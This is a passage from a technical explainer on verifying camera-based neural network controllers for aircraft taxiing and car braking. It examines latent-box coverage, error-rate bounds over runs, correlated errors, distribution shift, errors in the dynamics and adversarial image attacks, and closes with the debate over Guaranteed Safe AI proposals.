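| Collision avoidance | Accelerations of both aircraft, each second | No images; the controller reads the state | Not needed | VerticalCAS networks with a simple model of flight |
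| Taxiing with an image generator | None | Worst case over latent values within ±0.8 | Recall on the training images | X-Plane 11 |
| Face images | Position on a line between two latent points | Only images on that line | None | Celebrity photographs |
| Emergency braking | None | Worst case over latent values within ±0.01 | Comparison with sample images | CARLA |
| Lane following and drone | Starting states, with confidence over the sample | Worst case over the generator's images | Assumed closeness, checked by average error | X-Plane 11, CARLA, AirSim, a miniature car |
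| Taxiing with measured errors | TaxiNet's readings, at each step | Error frequencies replace them | 11,108 labelled images | Boeing's image set with a Markov model |

The miniature car is the only physical vehicle in the table. Three of the six cases use proofs that take the worst case over a generator's images, and the value of those proofs depends first on how many images they cover.

### How much of the latent distribution a proof covers

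One way to measure a box of latent values is by its share of the training distribution. The taxiing box of ±0.8 holds 64% of its uniform training distribution. For the braking generator, the appendix of Cai and colleagues lists four standard normal latent values. One such value lies between −0.01 and 0.01 with probability 0.00798, so all four do with probability

0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 4 in a billion. To hold 64% of this distribution, the box would have to extend to ±1.62, about 160 times as far in every direction.

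The braking proof holds despite the small box, since a worst-case proof needs no distribution, but it may cover very little variation in the images. A random draw of four standard normal values lies 1.9 units from the origin on average, while the furthest corner of the box is only 0.02 units from it. If raising one latent value by one unit brightened the image by a tenth of the grey scale, moving that value across the whole box would change the brightness by 0.002 of the scale, or about half of one grey level out of 256. The proof would then cover little more than a single image for each distance.

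The share of latent probability inside a box does not measure the share of real images that a proof covers. Cutting the taxiing box to ±0.8 removed 36% of the latent probability, yet *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* reports that this did not significantly reduce recall. Most of the discarded latent values apparently added few images that the camera would record. Conversely, a box with 100% of the latent probability covers no foggy images if the generator never learned to produce them.

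Cai and colleagues report no recall figure for the ±0.01 box. Akinwande and colleagues later compared the generator's images at the centre of that box with new frames from CARLA, and found that the generated images match the scene's average brightness but lose much of its structure. Because the generator's training data are unpublished, some of the mismatch may come from differences between the training frames and the new ones.

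The latent percentages matter when turning a worst-case proof into a probability. If the taxiing latents follow their training distribution and change independently with every image, all 16 images in a run fall inside the box with probability 0.64¹⁶. The proof would then guarantee safety for only about 0.08% of runs, although many of the others might also be safe. Guaranteeing safety for 95% of runs would require a box of ±0.998, which includes nearly all the edge artefacts that the cut was meant to remove. If the latents instead stay fixed for the whole run, the existing box already covers 64% of runs.

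Restrictions on physical latent variables are easier to interpret. For the colour braking system, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the adversarially trained generator with what they call a stochastic world model, an image generator whose latent variable is the sun's altitude. It ranges from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon, so the proofs don't cover night. They don't cover rain or fog either, because the generator has no variable for them. An engineer can see these gaps from the list of variables and their ranges, but can't tell what is missing from a range of ±0.01 on four unnamed numbers.

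### How small errors add up over a run

Suppose that at each step, the real image falls outside the set covered by the proof with probability at most η. Over T steps,

Pr(at least one image outside the set) ≤ T × η

This holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

With a per-image rate of η = 0.001, the bound on the share of runs left without a guarantee is 1.6% for the 16 images in which the taxiing aircraft settles near the centreline, and 23.8% for the 238 images of the longest braking run. Assuming independence would lower the second figure only to 21.2%.

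To limit the total to 1% over 238 steps, η must be at most 0.000042. Engineers could support that figure with 95% confidence by testing about 71,000 independent images and finding none outside the set. Or they could test 299 independent runs and find no run with such an image, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%. At 238 images per run, the second test also uses about 71,000 images, but it is easier to carry out properly because the images within a run don't have to be independent.

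Existing test sets are much smaller. Akinwande and colleagues set aside 2,487 images from 50 runs to evaluate their colour world model. They measured average errors, not how often an image falls outside a set. Even if every image had fallen inside its set, 50 runs would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of runs contain an image that falls outside.

The taxiing aircraft may remain safe after a missed image. If one unexpected steering command leaves it in a cell from which the proof guarantees safety, the proof applies again from there. So T × η bounds the chance that the proof fails to apply at some point, and the chance of leaving the runway may be far lower.

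However, the bound puts a time limit on the taxiing proof, which has none in the surrogate system. At one image per second and η = 0.001, the bound reaches 100% after 1,000 seconds.

### Which states the error rate has to describe

The rate η has to hold for the states the vehicle is in when it takes its images. Testing on evenly spread states can give a very different rate.

The taxiing images come from 10,000 states spread evenly over positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees in either direction. The controller soon brings the aircraft into a much smaller region, which made up 4% of the grid in the rerun by Cai and colleagues. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the evenly spread images falls outside the set, and all of these misses occur in the central 4%. The miss rate there is then 0.001/0.04 = 2.5%, and the bound for 16 images taken there rises from 1.6%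 to 40%. If all the misses instead occurred at steep headings near the edge, an aircraft that started near the centre might never encounter them.

Error rates do vary this much in practice. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues' tables, TaxiNet puts 84% of centred aircraft in the correct position category, but only 36% of those on the far right and 25% of those on the far left. They suggest this is because the training images mainly show aircraft following the centreline. Errors tend to lead to more errors, because a wrong turn takes the aircraft to positions where the network is less reliable. Their Markov model includes this effect, which a single average error rate would miss, because it has separate frequencies for each position.

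A new controller needs a new estimate of η, just as it needs a new conformal bound. Akinwande and colleagues collected their training and test images from runs in which the controller received the true distance instead of an estimate from the camera. A car that misjudges distances may brake later and spend more time close to the obstacle, in which case an average over the recorded runs would give those close views too little weight.

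Engineers can avoid the problem by requiring a rate of at most η in each state separately. The bound then holds for any controller and any path, but the engineers need enough test images from every part of the state space, including parts that a good controller rarely enters.

### Errors that come in groups

The bound T × η holds even when errors occur together. But many calculations multiply probabilities instead of adding them, which can leave out nearly all the risk from a lasting condition such as a wet runway.

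The condition doesn't have to last for the whole run. Suppose the aircraft leaves the runway only after five bad images in a row, and glare spoils 1% of images. If glare in one image continues in the next with probability r, the probability that five given consecutive images are all bad is 0.01 × r⁴.

| Duration of glare | r | Probability that five given images are all bad |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 0.01 | 1 in 10 billion |
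| 2 images on average | 0.5 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10 images on average | 0.9 | 1 in 152 |
| Whole run | 1 | 1 in 100 |

At 20 images per second, ten images take half a second. Glare affects 1% of images in every row of the table, so engineers can't tell which row applies from a test set of unrelated images. They need recordings of whole runs.

Worst-case treatment of the latent variables avoids the problem, because it already covers runs in which glare persists. For any pattern of dependence between images,

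Pr(safe) ≥ Pr(all latent values stay in the box)

as long as the surrogate system describes the real one. The guarantee of Ma and colleagues has the same advantage. Ma and colleagues make only the starting state random, and that draw takes place before the first image.

A calculation that multiplies per-image probabilities from step to step can be wrong if a lasting condition affects several images. In the three-cell runway example, the aircraft moved from the centre to the edge with probability 0.005 and then failed to return with probability 0.02, which gave 0.0001 for both. If one lasting condition caused both failures, the probability could be as high as 0.005, or 50 times the calculated value. The model of TaxiNet's run-time check multiplies probabilities in the same way. If rejection depended entirely on a lasting condition, the aircraft would abort after 18% of first attempts.

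The worst-case approach includes sequences that can't happen. Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun's altitude fixed during each training run, but their proofs let it change at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to directly overhead and back within a tenth of a second. A car that is safe in any steady light could fail verification because of such a sequence.

One remedy would be to make the sun's altitude a third state variable that never changes during a run. Dividing it into 100 intervals would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to a million. The proof would also no longer cover lighting that changes while the car is braking.

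### Conditions that change after deployment

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of input images and a test set drawn independently from it. They leave relaxing both assumptions to future research. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* also leaves other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

The worst-case proof does not depend on how often familiar conditions occur, but the error table for TaxiNet does. If an airport becomes foggier, and the generator can already produce fog for latent values inside the verified box, the proof still holds. The table would need new frequencies, because fog would account for a larger share of the images.

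Neither approach covers a completely new condition. When the guarantee is a probability over starting states, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a controller has a guarantee of 97% and a tenth of its trips now take place on roads unlike any in the sample. If the other trips still follow the original distribution, the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 97% = 87.3%. This calculation counts every trip on the new roads as unsafe, though the controller may well perform safely on them.

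Ordinary held-out tests don't measure this risk. Akinwande and colleagues separated their training and test data by run, so no test image comes from a run the generator had seen. But all 240 runs took place in one simulated town, with the same range of sun altitudes. A low error on the test images is therefore good evidence about other runs in that town but little evidence about other towns. The CARLA images of Ma and colleagues come from several towns, so engineers could run a better test by keeping one town out of the training data.

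Engineers could also look for changes during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that repeated failures of their run-time check could make the aircraft slow down or alert an operator, since the cause might be bad weather or a faulty sensor. If the verification used an image generator, the vehicle would have to compare its steering angle with the verified range for its current state. It would need a source other than the camera for that state, because the test is meant to check the camera. An aircraft with accurate satellite positioning could make the comparison, though it might then not need the camera for steering.

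### Errors in the dynamics

The model also includes the equations for the vehicle's motion, which most of the cases treat as exact. Akinwande and colleagues allow for disturbances in their general description of a control system, but set them to zero for both the aircraft and the car.

The braking car's dynamics fix its deceleration at 2.53 m/s² with the brake off and 7.93 m/s² with full braking. At 20 m/s, the modelled car needs about 26 metres to stop. If a wet road limited its deceleration to 5 m/s², it would need just over 40 metres. Any verified cell between those two distances at that speed would then be unsafe, even if the camera and controller worked perfectly.

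Slopes also matter, particularly where the proof relies on the car slowing down without braking. From 8 metres per second, the modelled car coasts to a stop within 12.9 metres. A 10% downhill slope would reduce its deceleration by almost 1 metre per second per second and increase that distance to about 21 metres. The real controller might brake in time, but a proof that depended on coasting would no longer apply.

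Feedback can correct some errors in the dynamics. Suppose a steady crosswind turns the taxiing aircraft's nose to the right by 1 degree per second. With perfect estimates, the aircraft settles 1/0.74 = 1.35 metres right of the centreline, where the control law steers 1 degree to the left. It stays well inside the runway, although it may settle outside the region computed in the proof for still air.

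A verifier can include such effects if engineers specify limits for them. The reachable set then has to cover every disturbance within those limits at every step. If the car's deceleration could be up to 1 metre per second per second weaker, the upper bound on its speed would be 2 metres per second higher after two seconds, or nearly seven rows of the grid. Many cells that now pass would probably become unresolved.

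The collision avoidance analysis includes uncertainty about motion from the start, but its result depends on the probability assigned to each acceleration. Katz and colleagues assume that a pilot with an active advisory accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. If the true figure were 30%, a pilot would be about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as likely to accelerate in the wrong direction for ten seconds in a row. The published bound would not apply to such pilots, and engineers would have to recalculate it.

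### Deliberate attacks

An attacker doesn't choose images at random, so no distribution of natural images describes an attack. A rate η of one in a million in ordinary traffic doesn't limit the risk from someone who can produce a bad image whenever it would do the most harm. Similarly, if only 3% of starting states are dangerous, a driver who deliberately pulls out in front of the car can choose one of those.

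Worst-case proofs are stronger in this respect, but only against attacks that stay within the states and images they cover. The braking map covers every starting state in a verified cell, including one chosen by an attacker. It doesn't cover a sticker on the obstacle or interference with the camera signal, because the generator never learned to produce images with either.

The widened surrogate system in the theorem of Ma and colleagues would give some protection against attacks, because its margin ε covers differences caused by an attacker as well as those caused by flaws in the generator. If generated images match real ones to within 0.3, for example, ε = 0.5 would also cover an attack of size 0.2.

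Attacks on small areas quickly exceed such an allowance. Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, and changing four moves it by √4 = 2, so ε would have to be at least 2 to cover a white patch of four pixels on the runway. But that ε also lets an attacker change all 128 pixels by 2/√128 = 0.18 each. Julian and colleagues steered the simulated aircraft off the runway with changes of only 0.028 per pixel, about a sixth as large. A proof with ε = 2 would also have to show that those attacks can't succeed, so it would fail for any controller with the same weakness.

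A more useful defence would describe the attack directly, for instance as a patch of limited size that may appear anywhere in the image. The verifier would have to check each possible position of the patch, but it wouldn't have to allow small changes across the whole image at once. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* proposes a related extension that combines the generator's variation with pixel noise.

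### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The taxiing analysis has a similar structure, with a world model that consists of the dynamics and the image generator, and a specification that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline.

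Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To apply a proof to the world, engineers need an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson argues that they can't expect to have either for the most serious AI threats, which may involve biology or human society.

The vehicle cases partly support this objection. The braking system has two state variables, simple equations of motion and a stationary obstacle, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Such a guarantee would be far harder to establish for a system that influences people or markets, because nobody has a short list of state variables for those.

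Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee relative to an imperfect model can still be valuable, as it is in other branches of engineering, and that the approach doesn't require a model of the entire world. Her argument is reasonable for systems with a narrow task. Engineers can compare a model of a taxiing aircraft with thousands of real runs and estimate how often the model fails. Her argument is less convincing for rare catastrophes, because there are no comparable runs from which to estimate η.

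Another response is to avoid relying on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio (another co-author of the proposal) and colleagues weight many hypotheses about the world by how well they fit the data. They bound the probability of harm using hypotheses that are both plausible and pessimistic. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could train several image generators and accept a controller only if the proof succeeds with all of them. One generator might produce the gaps between centreline dashes even if another never did. But the method still assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the candidates, and generators trained on the same 200 metres of runway would probably share many omissions.

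Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds research on the proposal's components through its Safeguarded AI programme. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-wrote the 2026 braking study by Akinwande and colleagues. The study's physical latent variables make it easier to see which conditions a proof is meant to cover, but not whether the generator reproduces those conditions correctly. The study also cites evidence that failures found in world models occur in real systems. This makes such models useful for finding faults, but a safety proof requires the converse, that every failure of the real system also occurs in the model.
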